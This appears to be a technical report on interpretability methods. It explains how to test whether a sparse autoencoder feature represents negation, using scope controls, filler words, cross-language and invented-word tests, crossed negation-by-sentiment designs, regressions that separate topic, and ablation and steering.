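A feature that fires on negated words may be responding to scope, or it may fire on any word that follows "not" closely. To separate these possibilities, the same word has to appear inside and outside the scope at an equal distance from the cue:

- "The old man is not really very happy." Here "happy" is inside the scope.
- "The man who is not here is happy." Here it is outside the scope.

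In both sentences, "not" is the fifth word and "happy" is the eighth. The two controls replace "not" with "now". Suppose the activation on "happy" is 4 inside the scope and 1 outside it, and 0.5 in both controls. Having "not" instead of "now" then adds 3.5 inside the scope and 0.5 outside it, which leaves a scope effect of 3. A feature that just reflects a recent "not" would have a scope effect near zero.

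In this pair, the word outside the scope of "not" is also in a different clause. This is a weakness, because Kletz and colleagues' results for ordinary words suggest that being in the same clause can matter by itself. A stricter pair is "He did not live happily" and "He did not, happily, fall". If the tokenizer treats the comma as a token, "happily" is two tokens after "not" in both sentences, but "not" negates it only in the first.

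*Thunder-NUBench* (2025) has sentences for larger tests. Each of its questions gives a sentence and four rewritten versions. One negates the whole sentence, and the others are a local negation, a contradiction and a paraphrase. Local negations help test scope because they contain a negation cue but don't negate the main statement. Contradictions and paraphrases show whether a feature responds to any change in meaning or wording.

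People still need to mark the scope of a negation, or at least check it. Councill and colleagues trained a program to find the scope in reviews. It scored 80.0% on individual words, a measure that combines missed words and false alarms, but identified only 39.8% of the scopes exactly. Language models are more capable, but *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) found that they also recognise scope imperfectly, and that the difficulty depends on the answer format.

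Which words are marked as negated also depends on the annotation rules. Councill and colleagues marked only "quite" as negated in "Not quite as great" because the thing is still great. They left "cinema" out of the scope in "Not top-drawer cinema, but still good" because it is still cinema. BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts marked for negation, always includes the whole adjective phrase in the scope. A feature could look accurate under one set of rules and inaccurate under the other, so it is safest to test on words where the rules agree.

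### Questions, "if" and "any"

A feature for contexts that allow "any" would pass all the tests so far that compare negated sentences with plain statements. Questions and clauses that begin with "if" can expose it, and the test should include them both with the word and without it:

| Sentence | Feature for the word "any" | Feature for contexts that allow "any" | Negation feature |
|---|---|---|---|
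| She did not drive. | no | yes | yes |
| Did she drive any cars? | yes | yes | no |
| If she drives, call me. | no | yes | no |
| She drove any car she wanted. | yes | no | no |
| She drove. | no | no | no |

In "She drove any car she wanted", "any" means roughly "no matter which". Linguists call this free-choice "any", and Blanchette and Lukyanenko (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Acceptability and Felicity of English Negative Dependencies*, distinguish it from the "any" that depends on negation. The example is useful here because "any" appears in a plain affirmative statement.

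Their paper also explains why such a feature is easy to confuse with scope. "I didn't see anybody" is good English but "Anybody didn't see me" is not, because the negation has to come before "anybody" and stand above it in the grammatical structure. The part of a sentence where "not" allows "any" is therefore much the same as the part it negates. Questions and sentences with "if" will separate the two readings, but more examples with "not" won't.

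Neuronpedia's page for feature 29194 in an SAE for Gemma 2 27B shows why this control is needed. One automated label is "not, no, never, cannot". Another adds "only" when it restricts something, as in "Only Ann came". That sentence implies that nobody else came, so firing on "only" could be part of a broad representation of negation. But "only" also allows "any", as in "Only Ann saw any staff". If the feature also fires in questions and after "if", a label that mentions "any" would fit better.

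### Other languages

Translation changes the spelling of the cue and often its position. In German, "nicht" follows "ist" in "Das Zimmer ist nicht offen" ("The room is not open") but comes at the end of "Ich kaufe das Auto nicht" ("I am not buying the car"). Czech uses a prefix, so "vidím" means "I see" and "nevidím" means "I don't see". A feature for the English word should not fire in either language, and a feature for the position after an auxiliary should not fire on "nevidím", which has no auxiliary. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, by Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, provides paired examples in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian that differ in negation.

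Spanish and Italian are less suitable for a word they share with English, such as "no". Italian is useful for another purpose, because one negation can require two negative words. Blanchette and Lukyanenko quote "Non ho visto nessuno", literally "I have not seen nobody", which means that the speaker saw nobody. A feature for negative words could fire twice in this sentence, although the sentence contains only one negation. English speakers usually understand "I didn't see nobody" in the same way, but they take "Nobody didn't see me" to mean that everybody did. A feature that fires at the end of negated clauses should therefore not fire at the end of "Nobody didn't see me".

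We have good evidence that models share some grammatical features across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in two models: Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, designed for many languages. For each concept in each language, such as past tense in French, they trained a classifier on activity in the model's middle layer. They then estimated which SAE features most influenced the classifier and compared the top 32 across languages.

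The overlap between two lists, measured as the number of features they share divided by the number in either, was as high as 50%. Two lists of 32 with that overlap share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. In Llama, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of those features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

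Some of the overlap may come from features that help with many concepts, since the features for different concepts also overlapped by 13.9% on average, and those for singular number and masculine gender by 40.6%. The overlap of up to 50% for the same concept is still well above the average for different concepts.

The evidence for negation is weaker. Brinkmann and colleagues mention "negative polarity", by which they mean the grammatical marking of negation and not words like "any", as an exception to the general agreement between Llama and Aya. They tested how single features affect translation only for tense, gender and number. We therefore can't assume that negation has features as widely shared as those for gender. However, the three features Nguyen and colleagues selected largely separate negated from affirmative sentences in four languages.

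Firing in several languages also doesn't show that a feature represents negation. The feature could respond to "not", "nicht" and "không" as translations of one another, whether or not they negate anything. The German sentence "Das Wort nicht hat fünf Buchstaben" ("The word nicht has five letters") tests this because it mentions "nicht" without using it to negate anything.

A feature's failure to fire on negation in another language is weak evidence too, because the SAE may work less well in that language. Brinkmann and colleagues' SAE for Llama recovered 93% of the model's predictive performance on English text but 81% on Chinese. If a feature doesn't fire on Chinese negation, a labeller should check the SAE's reconstruction on Chinese text before deciding that the feature is specific to English.

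### Invented words

Sentences with invented words, such as "The blick is not dax", remove familiar phrases, facts about the world and the usual associations of the predicate. A feature for negation should still fire on "not", or on the negated word "dax", as it does in sentences with real words. A feature for particular phrases, such as "not sure", should not fire. Replacing "not" with an invented word, as in "The blick is wug dax", tests for syntactic position, since only a feature for that position should fire on "wug".

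Tariq and colleagues used invented words to study negation in Gemma 2 27B. They report that a small set of features in layer 10 responds to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and conclude that these features represent negation as a general operation instead of detecting words. They also report that they could reverse the model's logical state through these features, and that removing features from early layers weakened later representations by about 40%.

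The response to "fail" and "un-" is the most persuasive evidence of what makes the features fire. Neither looks much like "not" or normally appears in its position, and an invented predicate has no good or bad associations that could explain the result. But a set of features can respond to four cues because one detects "no", another detects "never", and so on. To show that a single feature represents negation, we need that feature's response to each cue. A feature that detects a list of negative expressions would also pass this test unless the test included quoted cues. The reversal and removal results concern what the features do in the model and don't settle what they detect.

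Tariq and colleagues contrast this with GPT-2 Small, which scored close to chance on their logical tasks, and conclude that small models don't encode negation as a logical operation. The score alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a model can respond strongly to "not" and still answer wrongly, as Zhou and colleagues found in Llama.

Automated labels don't help much with this layer. Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 12676, which is in the same SAE as the feature that may fire on "only". One method labels it "negation and punctuation", and another labels it as common function words such as "a", "it" and "is". "Not" is at the top of the list of tokens the feature promotes. The page has no example activations, so choosing between the labels would require running test sentences like the ones above.

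### A word bound to a role

Some features may represent neither a word nor a position but a word in a particular position, such as "not after an auxiliary". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models store many things in this way. They describe a sentence as a set of words, each bound to a role such as subject or object. Every word $i$ has a vector $f_i$ and its role has a vector $r_i$, and the sentence is the sum

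$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. If a word's vector is (2, 1) and its role's vector is (1, 3), the pair becomes the four numbers 2, 6, 1 and 3. The same word in another role gives different numbers, so the sum of the pairs differs between "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor", whereas a plain sum of word vectors would be the same for both.

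Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear transformation, to sentences of that form with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models' vectors at the full stop, and more than 90% in the vectors of three models designed to represent whole sentences. An SAE they built from the formula performed about as well as one trained in the usual way. Their sentences all had the same structure and contained no negation, so they didn't test binding for "not", though their results make it plausible.

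A feature for "not" bound to the slot after an auxiliary would fire in "The room is not open" and stay silent on both the quoted "not" and the "now" in "The room is now open". It would pass the filler and quotation tests, just as a negation feature would. The difference appears with the other cues:

| Sentence | "Not" anywhere | Slot | "Not" in the slot | List of negative words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
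| The room is not open. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The room is now open. | no | yes | no | no | no |
| The word not has three letters. | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| The word never has five letters. | no | no | no | yes | no |
| He left without a key. | no | no | no | yes | yes |

A feature that fires only on "not" in a particular syntactic position doesn't prove that the model binds words to roles, because ReLU can create the same pattern from two separate signals. Suppose the word "not" and the position each add 1 to the feature's value before ReLU, and the bias is −1.5. With both present, the result is 0.5 and the feature fires. With only one, the result is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero.

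The values before ReLU can distinguish the two cases. Let $p$ be the encoder's output with the bias included, and compare "not" with "now" in the slot and in quotation:

$$I = p(\text{not, slot}) - p(\text{now, slot}) - p(\text{not, quoted}) + p(\text{now, quoted})$$

With separate signals, the four values are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and $I$ is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the feature instead responds to a bound pair that adds 1 only when "not" is in the slot, and the bias is −0.5, the values are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and $I$ is 1. A negation signal would also make $I$ positive, so this calculation is useful only for a feature already shown not to respond to other cues.

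A feature that fires on the negated word can also bind a role to a specific word. If it binds the role "negated predicate" to the word "happy", it fires on "happy" in both "not happy" and "never happy" but not on "open" in "not open". A labeller who varied only the negation cue would call it a feature for negated words in general. Testing new predicates, real or invented, would show that the label should be "'happy' under negation".

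## Separating negation from sentiment and topic

The controls for the word and its position used neutral predicates such as "open", so they can't show whether sentiment affects a feature. A feature might fire on "not open" but three times as strongly on "not happy", or it might not fire on "not open" at all but fire on both "not happy" and "sad". To find out, a labeller has to vary negation and sentiment independently, and then vary topic and style independently of negation too.

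### The crossed design

A crossed design contains every combination of polarity and valence. The affirmative sentences use "now" as a filler:

| | Good adjective | Bad adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The guest was now happy. | The guest was now sad. |
| Negated | The guest was not happy. | The guest was not sad. |

The labeller writes such sentences for many pairs of adjectives and averages the feature's activation at the full stop in each of the four groups. Let $H$ and $S$ be the averages for the affirmative sentences with good and bad adjectives, and $N_H$ and $N_S$ the averages for the negated ones. Three contrasts summarise the result:

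$$\text{polarity} = \frac{N_H + N_S}{2} - \frac{H + S}{2}$$

$$\text{valence} = \frac{S + N_S}{2} - \frac{H + N_H}{2}$$

$$\text{composed sentiment} = \frac{N_H + S}{2} - \frac{H + N_S}{2}$$

The polarity contrast is positive if the feature is more active in negated sentences. The valence contrast is positive if it is more active with bad adjectives, and the composed-sentiment contrast if it is more active when the whole phrase is unfavourable. These two features are invented for illustration:

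| | happy | not happy | sad | not sad | Polarity | Valence | Composed sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.75 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Feature B | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.65 |

For feature B, the composed-sentiment contrast is (1.9 + 2.4) / 2 − (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 2.15 − 0.5 = 1.65. Feature A responds to negation, or at least to "not", and hardly responds to sentiment. Feature B mostly responds to unfavourable phrases, with or without "not".

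A labeller who tested only "happy" and "not happy" would take both for negation features, because "not" raises A's activation by 2.9 and B's by 1.8. The formulas show why:

$$N_H - H = \text{polarity} + \text{composed sentiment}$$

$$N_S - S = \text{polarity} - \text{composed sentiment}$$

Adding "not" to a positive adjective changes both negation and sentiment, so the pair measures only the sum of the two contrasts. For feature B, the sum is 0.15 + 1.65 = 1.8. With "sad" and "not sad", the sentiment contrast is reversed and the difference is 0.15 − 1.65 = −1.5, so adding "not" lowers B's activation. Test sentences copied from reviews are especially likely to combine the two contrasts in this way, since reviewers mostly negate positive words.

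The contrasts need standard errors calculated across adjective pairs, because fifty sentences with "happy" and "sad" mostly repeat one measurement. If a contrast varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 across 25 pairs, its standard error is 0.16. Feature A's composed-sentiment contrast of 0.15 could then easily be chance, but feature B's valence contrast of 0.65 is about four standard errors from zero and is unlikely to be.

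The four averages also help in interpreting the contrasts. A feature that fires only on "not sad", with averages of 0, 0, 0 and 4, has contrasts of 2, 2 and −2. Three contrasts of equal size always mean that one group differs from the other three, so a good label here would be "negated bad word" rather than a mixture of negation, valence and sentiment.

ReLU can create a composed-sentiment contrast by itself. Suppose negation adds 2 to a feature's value before ReLU, a bad adjective adds 1, and the bias is −1.5. The four values, in the order of the table, are −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and the composed-sentiment contrast is zero. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which changes the contrast to −0.5, as though the feature responded more strongly to favourable phrases. Calculating the contrasts on the values before ReLU as well will reveal this.

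Words with negative affixes, such as "unhappy", don't belong in the main set. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) suggests that affixes are an even stronger cue for sentiment than separate words such as "not". In its tests, models classified sentiment slightly less accurately after attempts to replace words like "unhappy".

### What a feature can reflect at "not"

"The guest was not happy" and "The guest was not sad" are identical up to "not", so every feature has the same activation on "not" in both. Call it $n$, and let $m$ be the activation on "now" in the two affirmative sentences. At this position, the contrasts are

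$$\text{polarity} = n - m, \qquad \text{valence} = 0, \qquad \text{composed sentiment} = 0$$

Both values are zero for every feature, even a perfect sentiment feature, so they aren't evidence that a feature ignores sentiment. A clearly non-zero value would mean the test has an error, such as reading the activation from the wrong token. The combined sentiment of "not" and the adjective can appear only from the adjective onwards.

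Changing the start of the sentence shows how much the earlier text affects the activation on "not". Here are two more invented features, with their activations on the last word:

| Text so far | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|
| After a lovely dinner, the guest was not | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| After an early dinner, the guest was not | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| After a dreadful dinner, the guest was not | 5.0 | 3.0 |
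| After a dreadful dinner, the guest was now | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Feature C fires only when "not" is present, and it fires about a quarter more strongly in an unpleasant context. Feature D responds to the unpleasant context and barely responds to "not". However, the context also changes which words are likely to come next, so C's increase may reflect the prediction of a word such as "amused" rather than the mood of the sentence.

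At the adjective, the model can combine "not" with "happy", but it may do so in a way that carries no composed sentiment. Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that the vector at a negated word is roughly a sum of one part for "not" and another for the word. Suppose this were exactly true, and write $u$ for each part and $w$ for a feature's encoder vector. Before ReLU, the composed-sentiment contrast would be

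$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot \left[ (u_{\text{not}} + u_{\text{happy}}) + (u_{\text{now}} + u_{\text{sad}}) - (u_{\text{now}} + u_{\text{happy}}) - (u_{\text{not}} + u_{\text{sad}}) \right] = 0$$

Every part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero for any encoder vector. If a feature has a nonzero composed-sentiment contrast before ReLU, the model must have done more than add the two parts. Zhou and colleagues also say that addition alone can't explain how models understand negation.

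The same cancellation rules out explanations based only on which words occur. Such explanations are a serious concern in research on emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, and reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts can be read from a model's activity, even on new topics and in stories that never name the emotion. In one story meant to convey "desperate", a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it uses many words that often occur near it. In a crossed design, the favourable and unfavourable groups contain exactly the same words, so an average of word vectors can't tell them apart.

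Neutral predicates add a third level to the design. Feature A should be as active in "The lid was not metallic" as in "The guest was not happy", and inactive in "The lid was also metallic". A sentiment feature should respond about equally to both sentences about the lid. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) found that an older kind of network predicted neutral sentiment for "here" and "at home", with or without "not". Invented predicates, such as those in the syntactic tests, serve the same purpose.

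Some neutral words become good or bad when negated. Hii's *Using Meaning Specificity to Aid Negation Handling in Sentiment Analysis* gives the example of "no egg", which is bad news about an egg sandwich and good news in a vegan restaurant. "The door was not locked" can also be good or bad news, depending on the context. "Metallic" is a safer test word because few people care whether a lid is metallic.

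### Sentiment inside language models

Language models represent composed sentiment, so a feature like B is a realistic possibility. In the classic study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked directly, without an SAE, for a direction in the residual stream that separates good from bad. They used short artificial film reviews with adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible".

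They found the direction in five ways, including subtracting the average vector for bad adjectives from the average for good ones, and training a classifier. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. They then took the tokens in ordinary web text with the highest and lowest 0.1% of values along each direction. GPT-4 judged whether each token was positive or negative, and its judgement matched the direction in 78% to 89% of cases.

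To test whether the direction affects how the model classifies sentiment, the researchers paired favourable and unfavourable phrases from real film reviews and swapped their values along the direction. In Pythia 1.4B, this reversed the classification in 53.5% of cases for the best of the five directions, 12% to 17% for the other four, and 0.6% for a random direction. The best direction came from a method that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the model's answers, and the researchers warn that this method can overfit.

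In the first layer of GPT-2 small, negated words such as "fail" in "You never fail" and "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" had negative values along the sentiment direction. By layer 10, the value at the negated word had changed sign in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples, depending on the method. The median size of the flip ranged from 44% to 107%, and was below 100% for four of the five methods.

In this report's terms, the direction reflects valence in the first layer and composed sentiment later, so an SAE feature aligned with it could need a different label at each layer. The evidence comes from comparing layers on the same sentence. An affirmative control such as "Always doubt it" would strengthen it by showing how much of the change depends on negation.

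Tigges and colleagues also describe individual neurons that seem to help with the flip. One in layer 3 fires on "hesitate" after a negation, one in layer 5 on bad words after contractions such as "didn't", and one in layer 6 on "but" after "not bad". The "hesitate" neuron would have the one-group pattern described above. They traced its input back to a layer 1 attention head that attends from "hesitate" to a preceding "not" but not to a preceding "always". Neurons in the layer 2 MLP then pass on the difference. This would explain how the model does more than add "not" to "hesitate", although the researchers call these examples anecdotal.

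An older sentiment classifier also seems to have had units for negation. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) studied a network with 256 filters, each covering three to six words at a time. They measured how much of the network's prediction for "this is not good" passed through each filter, and found three filters that responded to "not good". They then took about 4,000 sentences from film reviews and looked at those in which these filters mattered most. The filters mostly captured negation, along with weakening phrases such as "mildly amusing" and a few apparent errors.

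A similar search for "not bad" found filters more focused on negation. But most of the ten example sentences are praise, including "never boring" and "not too pretentious". These filters could represent negation, the favourable sentiment of the whole phrase, or the negation of unfavourable words. Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't run the crossed comparison that would distinguish these possibilities. The argument from position doesn't help here, because a filter covers "not" and "bad" together.

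Language models can store sentiment at commas as well as at the words that express it. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, followed by a question about how one of them feels about an invitation. They replaced the information attention heads could take from the statements about parties with information from a version with the opposite feelings. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 75% when they replaced the whole statements, by 38% when they replaced only the words before the commas, and by 37% when they replaced only the commas.

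Punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text separated the statements from the question. The effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the words before them when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times that of the words when there were 22 extra tokens.

The pattern also appears in real film reviews. The researchers used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%). Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, almost half the effect. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports the same figures.

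A feature whose strongest examples are all commas and full stops may represent sentiment, even though it looks like a punctuation detector. This is a good reason to apply the crossed design at the end of the clause as well as on the adjective.

Later work complicates the idea that sentiment is a single direction. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) found that sentiment directions transfer well between kinds of text, but that a straight line only approximates sentiment. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found representations of particular emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good and bad may therefore be spread over several features, each detecting something narrower, such as anger.

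A feature can also predict sentiment well while having little effect on the model's own judgement. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) derived directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. Classifiers that used only these directions correctly identified the sentiment of 89% and 91% of tweets. Removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the activations. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points and were not statistically significant after correction.

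### Why "not bad" is weaker than "good"

People don't understand negation as a perfect reversal of sentiment, so a feature for unfavourable composed sentiment need not be equally active on "not happy" and "sad", or equally inactive on "happy" and "not sad". Feature B averages 1.9 on "not happy" and 2.4 on "sad", and 0.1 on "happy" and 0.9 on "not sad", but these differences don't rule out that it represents unfavourable composed sentiment.

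*The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports ratings for 3,207 words and phrases. People saw four terms at a time and chose the most positive and the most negative, which gave each term a score from −1 to 1. The word "not" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.959 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.735.

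These averages show what a feature that perfectly tracks human judgement would look like. Suppose that "happy" scores 0.6 and "sad" scores −0.6. "Not happy" would score 0.6 − 0.959 = −0.359, and "not sad" would score −0.6 + 0.735 = 0.135. Reversing the signs, so that higher numbers mean less favourable, gives these contrasts:

| | Polarity | Valence | Composed sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect flip | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
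| Human ratings | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Feature B | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.65 |

In the human ratings, the valence contrast is 42% as large as the composed-sentiment contrast, and the polarity contrast is 13% as large. For feature B, the figures are 39% and 9%. B's valence contrast is therefore about what we should expect from a good composed-sentiment feature, although it looked like a sign that B mixes two properties.

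Individual words can differ a lot from the average. "Good", "easy" and "better" have similar scores, between 0.49 and 0.60. With "never" in front of them, "never good" scores −0.54, "never easy" −0.11 and "never better" 0.67, since "never better" usually means that things are excellent. Hii quotes similar differences from a list of scores derived from tweets, which use a wider scale:

| Word | Score when not negated | Score when negated |
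|---|---|---|
| nice | 1.15 | −0.91 |
| beautiful | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| bad | −1.67 | 0.02 |
| terrible | −1.85 | −0.89 |

On this list, "beautiful" stays slightly favourable when negated and "terrible" stays clearly unfavourable. A feature that fired on "not terrible" would be correct according to these scores but wrong if negation simply reversed a word's score. Hii also points out that if "good" scores 0.66 and "terrible" scores −0.70, reversing the score for "terrible" would give "not terrible" 0.70 and rank it above "good".

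Experiments on how people interpret such phrases are consistent with this. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) used a crossed design in which 78 people placed phrases such as "really not good" on a scale between two opposites. They placed negated phrases on the opposite side from the adjective, but nearer the middle than the adjective's opposite. Another 55 people showed the same pattern. Brain recordings from a further 26 people suggested that negation weakens the representation of an adjective but doesn't turn it into that of its opposite.

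The asymmetry between positive and negative words probably has a social cause. Ruytenbeek's *Negated adjectives* reports that, in an experiment with 59 French speakers, negated positive adjectives suggested their opposites more strongly than negated negative ones did. Politeness may explain this, because people often soften "bad" to "not good" but have less reason to say "not bad" when they mean "good".

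The best way to check for composed sentiment is to compare the feature's activation with sentiment ratings of the exact phrases tested. If the activation follows those ratings across fifty negated phrases, including exceptions such as "never better", the feature probably represents composed sentiment. If it follows the ratings of the adjectives alone, it represents valence.

### Topic and register

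All four sentences in the crossed design are about a guest, so a feature for complaints or hotels would activate similarly in every group and its contrasts would be near zero. This keeps researchers from mistaking such a feature for negation, which is easy to do with ordinary text.

For example, suppose a feature activates at 3 on every sentence in complaints and at 0.5 on every sentence in other documents. A sample contains 1,000 sentences from complaints, of which 300 are negated, and 1,000 from other documents, of which 100 are negated. The average activation is (300 × 3 + 100 × 0.5) / 400 ≈ 2.4 in negated sentences and (700 × 3 + 900 × 0.5) / 1,600 ≈ 1.6 in affirmative ones. The feature seems to respond to negation, although negation doesn't change its activation within any document.

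The solution is to compare the feature's activation on negated and affirmative sentences within each of several documents on the same subject, such as complaints, recommendations and plain descriptions of one hotel. Averaging the differences over documents removes everything that stays constant within a document, including its topic. In the example, each difference is zero.

Casual writers use "isn't" where formal writers use "is not", so a feature that fires on "not" but not on "n't" will be more active in formal text and could look like a feature for formality. Comparing only sentences with the full form avoids this confusion.

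Register may also affect how a model represents sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o draft 300 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and write a favourable and an unfavourable version of each in eight styles, including formal, casual and child-friendly. After they removed events that failed their checks or lacked a version, 221 events and 3,536 texts remained. In three models, the average difference between the representations of favourable and unfavourable texts pointed in almost the same direction across styles, with median cosines of at least 0.95.

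For individual pairs of texts, however, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the rest varied consistently with style, so a feature could respond to unfavourable text only when it is formal. Much of the rest may just be wording, because texts about different outcomes need different words.

Du and colleagues' texts are a good model for a test of negation. The test would need two more versions of each text, both with the same meaning. One could say "The restaurant did not tell us about the change" and the other "The restaurant kept the change secret". Both would have the same event, style and sentiment, but only the first would contain a negation cue.

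Varying the topic while holding the sentiment constant also helps. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes without any emotion words, four for each combination of eight emotions and three topics. Grief, for example, appears in scenes about a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Another 96 scenes covered the same topics without emotion. Classifiers perfectly distinguished the emotional scenes from the neutral ones in six models.

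Topic alone can't explain this result, since both kinds of scene share the same topics. Keeman concludes that the models don't merely spot keywords. The result does rule out reliance on explicit emotion words, but a scene about grief may still contain words such as "urn" that often appear near emotion words. The averaged word vectors in *World Properties without World Models* use such associations and would be a good baseline for Keeman's scenes. Four scenes per combination is also very few for comparing topics within one emotion.

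### Fitting negation, sentiment and topic together

Negated and affirmative sentences in the same document still differ in sentiment. A regression can estimate the effects of negation, sentiment and topic together. For sentence $s$, let $N_s$ be 1 if the sentence is negated, $U_s$ be 1 if it is unfavourable and $T_s$ be 1 if it comes from a complaint:

$$f_s = \beta_0 + \beta_N N_s + \beta_U U_s + \beta_T T_s + \varepsilon_s$$

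Here $f_s$ is the feature's activation at the end of the sentence, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the part the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_N$ estimates how much negation changes the activation when sentiment and topic stay the same. With many documents, a separate constant for each document can replace $\beta_0$ and $\beta_T T_s$, which gives the within-document comparison again.

Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on every unfavourable sentence and 0 on all others. Suppose also that 75% of negated sentences are unfavourable, but only 45% of affirmative ones are. The mean activation is then 2 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.6 higher on negated sentences, so a simple comparison would suggest that negation raises the activation. A regression that includes both negation and sentiment correctly gives an effect of 0 for negation and 2 for sentiment.

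The regression needs an extra term when the effect of one variable depends on another. In the earlier example, the feature has an activation of 6 on "not" in complaints, 4 on "not" in recipes and 0 elsewhere, so the regression needs a term for negation in complaints, $N_s T_s$. Without it, the regression would attribute some of the difference between complaints and recipes to complaints that contain no negation, where the feature doesn't fire.

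A regression estimates its coefficients less precisely as its predictors become more correlated. With two predictors whose correlation is $r$, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. For $r = 0.3$, the standard error is 5% larger. For $r = 0.95$, it is 3.2 times as large, and the labeller needs about ten times as many sentences for the same precision. A coefficient near zero may then mean only that the data can't separate negation from sentiment. In a crossed design with equal groups, polarity, valence and composed sentiment are uncorrelated, so the standard errors aren't inflated.

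Random errors in the sentiment labels can make a sentiment feature appear to respond to negation too, and more data won't correct this. Suppose that negation and true sentiment each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that 30% of the variance in the labels is random error. A feature that rises by 1 with each unit of true sentiment and ignores negation would get a coefficient of about 0.64 for sentiment and 0.18 for negation. In a large enough sample, the 0.18 would be highly significant. Labels from a classifier that treats "not" as unfavourable can instead make the negation coefficient too low. It's safer to have people label the sentences, and to have them label a sample twice to estimate the error rate.

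Some combinations of negation, sentiment and topic rarely occur in ordinary text. If nearly every refusal in a chatbot's transcripts contains "cannot" or "not", a regression on those transcripts can't reliably distinguish a refusal feature from a negation feature. The labeller has to write the missing sentences, such as "I must decline" for a refusal without "not" and "The lid is not metallic" for negation without a refusal.

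## Testing what the feature does in the model

Even if every test of when a feature fires suggests that it represents negation, the feature may have no influence on how the model handles negation, because later layers may not use its decoder direction. To find out, a labeller has to change the feature's contribution while the model is running and compare the output with the original.

### Ablation and steering

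Zero ablation subtracts the feature's contribution from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In the earlier three-number example, the vector on "not" was (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), the activation was 1.5 and the decoder direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8). Ablation changes the vector to (1.1, 1.0, −0.7), which the later layers then use. On tokens where the feature is inactive, ablation leaves the vector unchanged.

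Mean ablation sets the feature's activation to its mean instead of zero. For a feature that fires on one token in 500, the mean is close to zero, so the two methods give nearly the same result. They differ much more for a feature that averages 40 in negated sentences and 36 in affirmative ones. Zeroing that feature in a negated sentence removes about 40 units, only 4 of which are related to negation, and may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. It is better to replace the activation with its value at the same position in the filler control, because this removes only the difference between "not" and "now".

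Ablation removes what the feature adds, but the signal its encoder detects can remain available to later layers. In the example, most of that signal remains because the encoder vector and decoder direction are nearly at right angles. The encoder gives 1.5 before the ablation and 1.26 after it. Running the encoder again on the ablated vector shows how much remains.

Steering adds the direction whether or not the feature is active:

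$$x' = x + c\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

A positive $c$ amplifies the feature and a negative $c$ suppresses it. In the example, $c = -1.5$ on "not" has the same effect as zero ablation, while $c = -6$ moves the vector to where an activation of −4.5 would put it. ReLU never produces negative activations, so strong suppression tests the model in a state that the feature can't produce by itself.

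### Error, strength and tokens

Some interventions also remove whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Arad and colleagues change one feature's activation, run the decoder, and replace the original vector with the result. If the SAE explains 65% of the variance, this discards the other 35%, and the model's output may get worse for reasons unrelated to the feature.

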